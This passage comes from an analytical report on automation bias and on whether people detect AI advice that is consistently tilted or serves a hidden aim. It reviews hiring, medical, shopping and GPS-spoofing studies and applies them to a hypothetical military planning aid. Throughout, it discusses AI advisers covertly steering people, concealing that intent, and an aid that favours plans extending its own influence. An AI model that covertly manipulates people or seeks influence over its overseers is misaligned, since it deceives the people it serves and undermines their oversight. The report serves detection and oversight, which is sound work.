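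There appears to be no exact replication, but two similar studies found that experience gave much better protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct treatment decisions from 77% to 45% among junior trainees, but only from 91% to 89% among senior ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The figure for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

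The size of the errors may explain some of the difference. The wrong estimates in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the ones that matched expert opinion. A senior trainee who reads a description of an obvious tumour next to a low risk estimate can see the problem without being suspicious of AI, but might well accept an estimate that was off by five points.

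*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some broader evidence that expertise helps people resist automation bias. It compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the others used online workers who had no stake in the result. Greater motivation, as well as greater knowledge, may explain why the experts did better. Parasuraman and Manzey, however, concluded from older research that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.

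Expertise may also help less when an aid leaves something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help.

### From obvious errors to a slight tilt

Applying these findings to a skewed aid is an extrapolation. Jones and colleagues' bad advisers were wrong half the time or always, and Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in nearly a third of the test cases. The questions in all these studies had definite answers. The river aid is rarely wrong, and only slightly, on questions that have no agreed answer. Its users should therefore have much weaker clues that it is wrong, and be slower to change how they treat it.

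A rough calculation shows how much weaker the evidence from the river aid is. Suppose a participant in the first experiment begins by thinking that the adviser is either right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten. Each error they learn about multiplies the odds that it is wrong nine times in ten by nine, so four errors multiply them by 6,561. After four errors, most participants still followed the adviser on the next question. For the river aid, using the multipliers from Wald's sequential test, four close calls would typically raise the odds of a 60% skew by about 8%. It would take roughly 440 close calls to provide as much evidence as those participants got from four short conversations.

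People might notice a skew even in an aid that is rarely wrong. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, trust fell sharply when the aid first failed after 20 correct diagnoses, so a rare error can make a strong impression if people see it. The river aid's errors are hard to see more because they are small than because they are rare. No warning light stays on to show the staff that the plan with the central pool was the wrong choice, and commanders in war seldom learn how the rejected plan would have gone.

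The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Disputing the river aid's ranking would also take extra work, since an officer would have to get new loss estimates from another source and argue with colleagues who see nothing wrong.

The extrapolation could fail for several reasons, and expert knowledge is the most likely. A planner who is certain that brigades need their own ammunition would not find the choice between the river plans close, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that someone who is confidently right resists a false argument fairly well. They also found that participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade, but this is weak evidence about professionals because only 3% of the ratings were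 "advanced". People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

Officers also have better reasons to pay attention than the participants did. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers, and each person worked alone through five conversations in a single sitting. A planning staff works with the same aid for months and talks about it. An officer who feels uneasy about central supply pools might dismiss the feeling until a second officer mentions having noticed the same thing. None of the experiments let participants compare notes. However, months of use could also make the staff more complacent.

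## Do people notice advice that is consistently tilted or serves a hidden aim?

Some experiments outside the military tested advice more like the river aid's than Jones and colleagues did, because the advice leaned consistently in one direction. In some of these experiments, the bias served no purpose. In the others, researchers gave an AI model an aim and hid it from the people it advised. Many participants followed the tilted advice, and noticing the tilt protected them less than one might expect.

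### An aid that is always wrong about the same thing

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got 50 right. It gave the same wrong diagnosis for the other ten, which were the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

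In the second of three experiments, people with the aid misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. The aided group made more of these errors as the session went on. After Vicente and Matute removed the aid, the group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the aid was removed. Other participants in that experiment worked alone first and misclassified only 7%, which showed that they could do the task, but their error rate still rose to 37% once they had the aid.

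Many participants noticed that the aid was wrong about at least some samples. In the second experiment, 58% of the aided group said they had detected errors, and in the third, 81% of participants did. Vicente and Matute did not ask whether the errors had anything in common, so their results don't show how many participants noticed a pattern.

Participants' opinions of the aid did not reliably predict who would follow it. In the second experiment, people who made more errors also rated the aid as more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), but there was no such relationship in the third. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so the correlation could have arisen because people who missed the aid's errors thought better of it as a result.

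Five samples in the unaided part of the second experiment had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had used the aid put an average of 2.9 of the five into the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for the others. In the third experiment the gap was larger, 3.7 against 2.7. These samples are the study's closest match to the river aid's close calls, and they show that people had carried the aid's bias over to cases it had never advised them on. Planners who had picked up an aid's bias in this way would be a poor benchmark for testing that aid.

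A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that a warning about AI errors weakened this effect, but people with the aid still made more errors than people without it.

Those participants were students and online volunteers who had learned the task minutes earlier. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians with expertise also did badly with a biased aid. Between April 2022 and January 2023, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed them. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Accuracy rose by 4.4% with a sound model and explanations,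 but fell seriously when the model was systematically biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not help clinicians recover from a biased model's advice. The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that the model had used. Some of these were plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and should have revealed the bias. Each clinician had only nine patients and could hardly have found the bias by comparing cases, so the explanations were their best chance.

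Advice can also mislead through its wording, even when its content is right. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But among people who started with the right answer, 5.6% abandoned it when the AI was also right, compared with 10.3% when the AI was wrong. One participant correctly judged that a patient's earwax needed no treatment, then switched after the AI stressed that the wax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss.

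Some of these people might have changed their minds on a second look without any AI, and the wording did not push them in any consistent direction. But an aid's wording could. For example, the river aid might rank the two plans equally but describe the risks of independent brigades more vividly, and a clerk who counted only rankings would miss this tilt.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

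Hiring experiments resemble the river case more closely, because the aid can favour one of two equally good candidates. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, showed 260 German-speaking participants two sets of eight job applicants. A simulated algorithm scored each applicant out of 100, and participants could change the scores. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names and photographs scored ten points lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

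Afterwards, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased version, 54 (42%) said yes, as did 15 of the 130 (12%) who had used the unbiased one. Few studies of noticing report this second figure, but the first is hard to interpret without it because some people will suspect any algorithm. The two rates give a d′ of about 1.0, which is well above zero but well below what people achieve with blatant errors. Participants would probably have noticed the bias less often without prompting, since the question told them what to look for.

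People with the biased version changed the scores by about a quarter more, and on average their changes favoured the Turkish applicants. Yet those who changed the scores most were no more likely to report a bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants corrected the scores one at a time without recognising what the errors had in common. If so, how well people corrected individual errors did not predict whether they would recognise the pattern. This is a weak test, though, because the measure counted every change, including those unrelated to the bias.

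People who were dissatisfied with the finalists for the manager's job were more likely to report a bias than those who were satisfied (52% versus 23%). But the finalists never included a Turkish applicant, so noticing the bias may have caused the dissatisfaction, rather than the other way around.

Earlier research had found that people follow an algorithm more readily when its advice matches their prejudices, a tendency called selective adherence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found some support for this. Participants with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were less likely to report the bias, although these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. By analogy, headquarters staff who already favor central control would have little reason to question an aid that kept recommending it.

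Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much of an aid's bias ends up in people's decisions. Their 528 participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and all four were equally qualified, so no single choice among them could be called a mistake. The fifth was less qualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study.

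Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With a moderately biased AI, their choices closely tracked its recommendations, whether it favoured white or non-white candidates. That AI favoured one group in between 61% and 84% of its recommendations, depending on the job and the groups compared. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed it about 90% of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Kyra Wilson, the lead author: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

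The mildest of these biases, 61%, is about the size of the larger river skew. If officers behave like Wilson and colleagues' participants, a headquarters using an aid that favours itself in 60% of close calls will favour the aid just as often. Participants' previous experience with hiring or with AI made no difference. The study is less informative about whether people notice bias, because each participant saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations and one severely biased set, which was too few to reveal a pattern.

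Evidence from professional recruiters is more hopeful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists from recruiters, from AI matching and from the two combined on a real recruitment platform. It reports that recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more human deliberation made the outcome fairer. But a recruiter who searches a CV database by hand can produce a fair list without noticing that the AI's list is unfair. Officers would get the same benefit only if they sometimes drew up plans without the aid.

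### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the remaining experiments, the researchers gave the AI the aim of moving people toward a particular choice. The person asking for advice would see much the same thing if the aim had come from the model itself.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues used GPT-4, now an old model, as a shopping assistant that steered people toward one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered the other way. Despite the title, 61% noticed the attempt. The steering still worked on them, though less than on the others.

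In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical problems about either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the adviser was meant to help, one was meant to covertly promote a harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus a set of psychological strategies.

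In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim adviser and 12.8% with the helpful one. For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but its main text gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The main text is probably right, because its figures produce the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report (0.68), while the figures in the abstract produce about 0.54.

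Most participants thought the adviser with the hidden aim was helpful, including 87% of those who asked it about purchases. Only 13% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their written comments, as did 8% of those who asked about emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. How researchers ask evidently matters a great deal. When Werner and colleagues asked participants directly whether the assistant was trying to influence their choice between just two products, 61% said it was.

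The largest of these experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), used five models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to an AI model. In some conditions the model tried to persuade them to take a sponsored book, and in one of these it also tried to hide that it was doing so.

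| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Overall identification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | About 12% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, sponsored books first, no persuasion | 26.8% | About 10% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| AI chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| AI chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

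Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate was roughly three times that with persuasion and twice that with concealed persuasion. The five models did not differ significantly.

The last column combines whether participants noticed a bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether participants had perceived any bias or promotion, and gave a score of zero to everyone who said no. The others named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the percentage of these that were sponsored. In the chat with persuasion, 22.3% reported a bias and were right about 80.1% of the books they named, which gives the overall 17.9%. (The two approximate figures in the table come from doing this calculation in reverse.) The scores are therefore low mainly because most people suspected nothing,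 since those who did suspect something could usually say what the AI was promoting.

This is somewhat encouraging for the corps, since it suggests that becoming suspicious is harder than finding the direction of a skew afterwards. But a shopper has all the evidence in a single conversation, while the river aid's close calls are spread over months and several shifts, so a suspicious officer would have much more trouble working out what they had in common.

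Concealment worked better than the 14.6% suggests, since about one person in ten reported a bias even when the AI did not try to persuade anyone. Only about five people in a hundred seem to have become suspicious because of the concealed persuasion.

The steered choices were not obviously bad. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the AI had persuaded kept their books about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The sponsored books were a random sample of popular titles, so many probably suited the reader well enough. Similarly, the plan with the central pool works, so the staff have no reason to ask, based on its results, why the aid recommended it.

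Knowing about the promotion did not help people much either. In another condition, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", but 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without a warning. Noticing also did little to help Vicente and Matute's participants who had detected errors, or the shoppers who noticed that Werner and colleagues' assistant was steering them. An officer who correctly recognises a tilt might still choose what the aid recommends.

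Reading the conversations afterwards may not reveal how much influence an adviser had. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to GPT-4o about everyday matters such as investing, loneliness or data privacy. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benevolent. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The results of four published methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that tried to predict the movement directly did somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. An auditor who searched an aid's messages for manipulative language could therefore miss the most influential ones.

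Researchers are also testing interfaces that warn users during the conversation, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) and *AI Watchdog* (2026). *AI Watchdog* separately measures whether people flag a suspicious message, whether they follow it anyway, and whether they later report having sensed manipulation.

### Hiding the influence weakens it

When the models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment hid their intent, fewer people reported a bias, but fewer were persuaded too. Compared with a chat that made no attempt to persuade, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share reporting a bias by about 13. Concealed persuasion raised them by 14 and about 5 points. Both effects shrank by roughly 60%, so the models persuaded about as many people for each person who became suspicious, whether or not they hid their intent. These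 figures are rough because few people reported a bias, but they give no sign that a model can hide its influence without losing some of it.

The relationship does not hold everywhere. When Sabour and colleagues gave their adviser psychological strategies as well as a hidden aim, 29% of people in the purchasing problems mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden aim, but no more of them switched to a harmful option. The percentages fit groups of 38, which would mean about 11 people against 5, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If the difference is real, such strategies can make people more suspicious of an adviser without making it more persuasive.

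A skew that is hard to see should therefore achieve less per decision. That is reassuring if the aid's aim depends on one particular decision, because a slight skew usually won't change it, but less so if the harm builds up over many decisions. The earlier calculation found that a corps needs 153 close calls to detect an aid that favours itself 60% of the time, and 617 to detect one that does so 55% of the time. By then, the first aid will have made about 15 more self-serving recommendations than a fair one, and the second about 31. Halving the skew doubles the number of extra self-serving recommendations made before the test is likely to detect it, because the test needs four times as many cases while the average excess per case only halves.

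The smaller skew also needs four times as long to do this. If the vendor replaces the model every few months with one that is not skewed the same way, the smaller skew will not last that long, and the larger skew would be the greater danger to the corps. If successive models are all skewed the same way, replacing them does not protect against the smaller skew.

### Would officers do better than shoppers?

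The shoppers had little at stake. Salvi and colleagues paid them $2 for about 11 minutes' work, and the books cost $7.40 on average. Someone who chooses a slightly worse novel loses very little, so it may be sensible not to wonder why a chatbot recommended it. A planning staff, by contrast, is responsible for two brigades and has trained for years to compare plans.

Training and responsibility are not enough to make people notice tilted advice, as Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians showed, although those clinicians were working from written cases. Officers also tend to have less time than a shopper, which matters because the recruiters produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. A staff has less evidence about whether it chose the right plan than a clinician has about a diagnosis, because the clinician may eventually get a test result.

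Participants in these experiments already had an idea of what a bias would look like, which officers would lack. Shoppers know that shops promote products, and people who screen job applicants have heard of racial discrimination, yet most participants did not report a bias. Few officers have had reason to consider whether a plan gives more work to the software that recommended it, so 42% and 22% probably overestimate how many would notice the river aid's skew.

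Officers also have colleagues, whereas these participants worked alone. The hiring study gives an idea of how much difference that could make. Suppose ten staff officers judge an aid independently, each with a 42% chance of reporting a bias if the aid is biased and a 12% chance if it isn't. If the commander acted on a single report, they would wrongly accuse a fair aid about 70% of the time. If they acted only when at least three officers reported a bias, they would catch a biased aid about 86% of the time and wrongly accuse a fair one about 10% of the time.

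This works only if someone asks all ten officers about the right bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach knew to ask about German applicants because they had created the bias themselves. Officers who share a doctrine and talk every day also don't judge independently, and if they have all learned the aid's bias, as people did in Vicente and Matute's study, they may all miss it.

These experiments all fitted into a single sitting, so it is hard to say what months of use would do. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could either increase an AI's influence or make people more sceptical. Two results suggest that influence might grow. Vicente and Matute's participants followed the biased labels more as the session went on. On the emotional problems in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people were somewhat more likely to move toward harmful options in later problems than in earlier ones, although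 this result just missed statistical significance.

These studies also provide little evidence about which officers would notice. In Sabour and colleagues' purchasing problems, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to move toward harmful options. People with more trust in AI may have been too, but that result was not statistically significant. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people who reported the bias had a lower opinion of algorithms in general, but they measured this after the task, so the biased algorithm might have caused it. None of these experiments directly tested whether people who catch errors also notice a consistent skew, by giving the same people an aid with planted errors and then a skewed one.

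## Could officers tell a hidden aim from a fault, an enemy deception or a difference of judgement?

Suppose the corps finds that the river aid ranked the self-serving plan first in 98 of 163 close decisions, and the commander accepts that the aid is skewed. Someone still has to find out why, because stale map data and an enemy inside the network need very different repairs. Jones and colleagues' results are discouraging, since their participants could barely tell deception from honest mistakes.

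### Six causes and the evidence that separates them

At least six things could produce this record. One is chance, since a fair aid would favour the self-serving plan at least 98 times in about six runs out of a thousand. Another is poor data, such as old road reports that make independent brigades look harder to supply than they are. The aid's training could be out of date, based on exercises in which brigades had few trucks and pooling worked better. The designers might have set it to conserve scarce shells, which favours a central pool. An enemy might have altered the model so that the corps keeps its ammunition in one place, where a missile could destroy it. Or the aid might be misaligned, and favour plans that give it more to do because influence helps it pursue its own aims.

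More cases will deal with chance. To separate the other five, the corps has to change something and see whether the skew survives.

| Cause of the skew | Rerun old cases with data gathered another way | Retrain on current exercises | Run the vendor's original copy | Give the aid's job in the plan to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Fades | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Outdated training | Persists | Fades | Persists | Persists |
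| Designers' priorities | Persists | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Enemy changes to the installed model | Persists | May fade | Fades | Persists |
| Misaligned ends | Persists | May persist | Persists | Fades |

A test distinguishes two causes if their entries in its column differ. Fresh data, for example, would distinguish poor data from every other cause. The effect of the designers' priorities persists in all four tests, so the best evidence of those priorities is the vendor's specification.

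Real cases could easily depart from these simple predictions. An enemy might feed the aid false reports without altering the model. Fresh data would then remove the skew, just as it would if the old data were stale. Analysts could distinguish the two by applying the direction-of-error test to the data itself. Errors in planted records should mostly favour the enemy, while those in stale records should favour nobody in particular. An enemy could also have corrupted the training data before the vendor built the model, and then the original copy of the model would be skewed too.

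The last column is the earlier test of replacing the aid with a human logistics cell, which can't by itself identify misaligned ends. Misaligned ends would make the skew fade when people took over the job, but so would two other causes. The aid may have learned the skew from exercises in which the plans it ran happened to score well, or the vendor may have rewarded the model for how often staff used it.

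Officers should be able to distinguish a hidden aim from a learned habit by how the aid adapts. Suppose the commander bans central pools. If the aid had only learned a habit of recommending them, the ban would remove the skew from its advice. An aid seeking influence would start to favour other plans that routed decisions through it, such as convoy routes that need recalculating every hour. This evidence could take months to collect, and an enemy who still had access to the model might adapt in the same way.

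### Why more counting does not help

The log of close calls can establish that there is a skew, but it cannot choose between causes that predict the same log. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

P(cause | record) = P(cause) × P(record | cause) / P(record)

As an invented example, suppose that before the count the commander gives a 50% chance that the aid is fair, 20% that its training is outdated, 15% that its designers built in the bias, 10% that its data is poor, 4% that an enemy has interfered and 1% that it is misaligned. Each of the five causes of bias would make the aid favour itself in 60% of close calls.

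A record of 98 in 163 is about 29 times as likely at a 60% rate as at a 50% rate. This lowers the probability that the aid is fair from 50% to about 3%. The probability of outdated training rises from 20% to 39%, and that of misaligned ends from 1% to 2%. Outdated training remains twenty times as likely as misaligned ends, and another thousand cases would not change that ratio. Two officers who initially disagreed about the aid's motives could therefore read the whole log and still disagree without either making a mistake.

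There may also be nothing wrong with the aid. Its advice may reflect an advantage of pooling that the staff missed, or give less weight than they do to a brigade commander's freedom to act. If experienced planners working without the aid also choose the pooled plan in 60% of close calls, the aid's advice is not skewed relative to theirs. Even if they choose it in only 50%, the gap may reflect a legitimate difference in priorities.

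The command can test for a difference of judgement by stating its own priority. It might say that it would accept a crossing that took an hour longer if the brigades kept their own artillery. An aid that had only weighed the matter differently should then change its rankings to match. But the staff must first agree on how much they value the brigades' freedom, and few headquarters will have quantified that.

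### Acting before anyone knows the cause

In the short run, the corps can protect itself without diagnosing the problem, by letting planners rather than the aid decide close calls. That works whether the cause is bad data, enemy deception or a hidden aim, and it does little harm to the quality of the decisions, because the plans in a close call are nearly equal.

The cause matters more when the staff decide what to do next. If the aid received bad road reports, only the plans that use those roads are affected, and the staff can still trust its ammunition forecasts. If an enemy is in the network, they may have tampered with everything on it, and other headquarters need a warning. If the aid has aims of its own, the staff have reason to doubt all the advice that nobody can check, even on subjects where no skew has appeared yet.

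The strike on the school at Minab shows how unstable a first diagnosis can be. According to Albergotti, suspicion fell mainly on AI in the days afterwards, and the blame moved to people and stale records only later. Military Times, citing CNN, reports that preliminary findings traced those records to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Palantir then upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. That fix addresses stale data, whoever was to blame for it, but it would not help with an aid that had accurate data and ranked the options in a biased way.

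### Ships, drones and aircraft with false positions

No published experiment appears to have given officers a decision aid with skewed advice and asked them to identify the cause. The closest situation that has been tested is GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. It is similar because the false position is plausible and the errors are deliberate and all in the same direction.

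The attacker can also keep each error small. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* that automatic detectors catch aggressive attacks on a drone but can miss slow, incremental ones. In their model, the attacker can push a drone that is heading north towards the north-east or north-west, but never turns it round.

A 2013 demonstration showed how this can look to a crew. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, a team led by the engineer Todd Humphreys took a briefcase-sized transmitter aboard a 213-foot yacht off Italy. Their faint signals gradually overpowered the real ones without setting off any alarm. When the navigation system reported that the yacht had strayed from its course, the crew corrected, and each correction took the yacht a little further off its true line. It ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres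 away. The electronic chart showed a straight line, although people on board could feel the turn and the wake was curved.

The evidence was available, but not on the instrument the crew steered by. The crew did notice a discrepancy, but they took it for ordinary drift and corrected it with the same instrument that was misleading them. A corps that responded to an ammunition shortage by asking the river aid for a better distribution plan would be doing much the same. The yacht is a single case, so it gives no detection rate, and it is unclear from the university's account whether the crew knew what the researchers were doing on the upper deck.

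Drone operators did considerably better in a simulator that Elfar and colleagues built. Each operator supervised several drones. The map showed each drone's GPS position, which might be false, while the camera showed the ground beneath its true position. At random moments the software prompted the operator to check whether a reported location was correct. Thirty-six people made 641 checks and got about 83% right, although this figure counts missed attacks and false alarms together as errors. They compared road patterns in 59% of the checks and were wrong in 15% of those. The error rate was 20% when they used terrain and 19% when they used landmarks.

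Two related papers report similar success. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, found that in 65% of sessions operators detected attacks with a success rate above 80%, but 17% of participants lost at least one drone because they judged wrongly. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two dominant operator strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to correct detections. They concluded that people could usefully help detect this kind of hacking.

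However, the operators had a great deal of help. The attacker couldn't tamper with the camera, the software alerted the operators when to look, and they knew from the question that the position might be false. They only had to judge whether the location was right, not whether an error came from an attack, a broken receiver or an old map. The 83% success rate is therefore evidence about the first step of detection, not the third.

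Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave thirty student pilots a more open problem in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*. The pilots made three simulated flights without any warning about spoofing. On one flight, false course and distance figures directed them toward the wrong airport. On another, in bad visibility, the display overstated their speed and directed them to the wrong runway. On the third, their indicated speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

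The pilots took 47 seconds on average to react to the anomalies. Experienced pilots handled the flights better and were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure. But every pilot seems to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. Durieux and colleagues also judged that looking for evidence to confirm a first guess was as common among the most experienced students as among beginners. That judgement depends on one analyst's coding and an untested measure. They don't report how many pilots eventually identified the spoofing.

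They also report that experience made reactions significantly faster, with averages of 52 seconds for beginners and 42 for the most advanced group. That claim is shaky because the test statistic they give, 221.9, is almost exactly what results from comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times. Such a comparison doesn't test whether pilots' reaction times differed with experience. The link between experience and better handling comes from a separate test.

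The pilots had an independent reference on these flights too. The moving map showed the aircraft's real path because the researchers could not falsify it, and they think it reduced the number of errors. The engine gauges and a gyroscopic airspeed indicator were also correct. But the pilots spent 71% of their looking time on the group of displays that included the false figures, and they hardly looked at the map on the second and third flights.

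An instrument failure was a sensible first guess, since student pilots meet broken instruments far more often than false satellite signals. Officers who blame a fault for the river aid's odd rankings will usually be right too, but they may not look for other causes. In this small study, more experienced participants flew better but did not make better initial diagnoses. If officers are similar, a good score on planted errors might predict who reacts well to a bad recommendation but not who finds its source.

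The river staff have no equivalent of the camera, but once a quarter the corps could list which decisions now pass through the aid and compare the list with the previous one, instead of judging each small change as it happens. This would be no stronger evidence of a skew than the count of close calls, because a fair aid's choices can also add up unevenly. It would at least show the commander how much authority had moved to the aid, whatever the cause.

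### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

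In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write this up in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

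Unnamed officials caught the error "only just before the planned operation", according to CNN's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They dug deeper into the report and found that AI had helped to write it. It is unclear why they looked, and Keating notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how they discovered the mistake. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have been reason enough, but choosing between two resupply schedules would not prompt the same scrutiny.

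This was a case of error. None of these accounts suggests that the chatbot had aims of its own, and Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst in its summary line but to the chatbot in the article itself. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers". In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

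Saying that the chatbot got it wrong also explains little. A misread manifest, an unreliable web page or a deliberately planted signal could each have led a chatbot to report the same false cargo, and it is not clear from the public accounts which of these happened. The officials did not need to know the cause to call off the boarding. They only had to establish that the intelligence did not support the claim, and the same check would have worked against a chatbot that was misleading them on purpose.

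It would be much harder to work out from many such cases why an aid keeps giving odd advice, because officers would first have to know which advice came from the aid. The people who received this report saw a normal intelligence product and had no reason to think a chatbot was behind it. If nobody had looked further, any later doubts would have been about the analyst or the command.

### Advice with the wrong reasons

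An officer trying to identify an aid's aim might start with the reasons it gives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such reasons matter to people choosing an adviser. Their 121 online participants in the US and UK filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots.

One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first chatbot recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because attending would show competence and strengthen the participant's reputation. The third appealed to the participant's own value but recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending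 oneself. Participants then said which chatbot they would want to ask about a decision like this.

Participants picked the third chatbot in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. The first two gave the same recommendation for different reasons, so the comparison between them is the useful one for the corps. The gap was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.7 to 7.2. When participants later chose among the same chatbots for new tasks, the gap was 4.9 points. Neither gap was statistically significant. So participants were not detectably less likely to pick a chatbot that recommended what their values favoured when it did so on grounds they cared less about.

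The third chatbot, which was the most popular, argued from the participant's own values, so it would be too strong to conclude that people ignore reasons. But Park and colleagues never offered a chatbot that combined the opposite recommendation with the other value, so the study does not show whether people liked the third chatbot's reasons or just wanted to hear the other side. The researchers also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they noticed that an adviser's reasons were odd.

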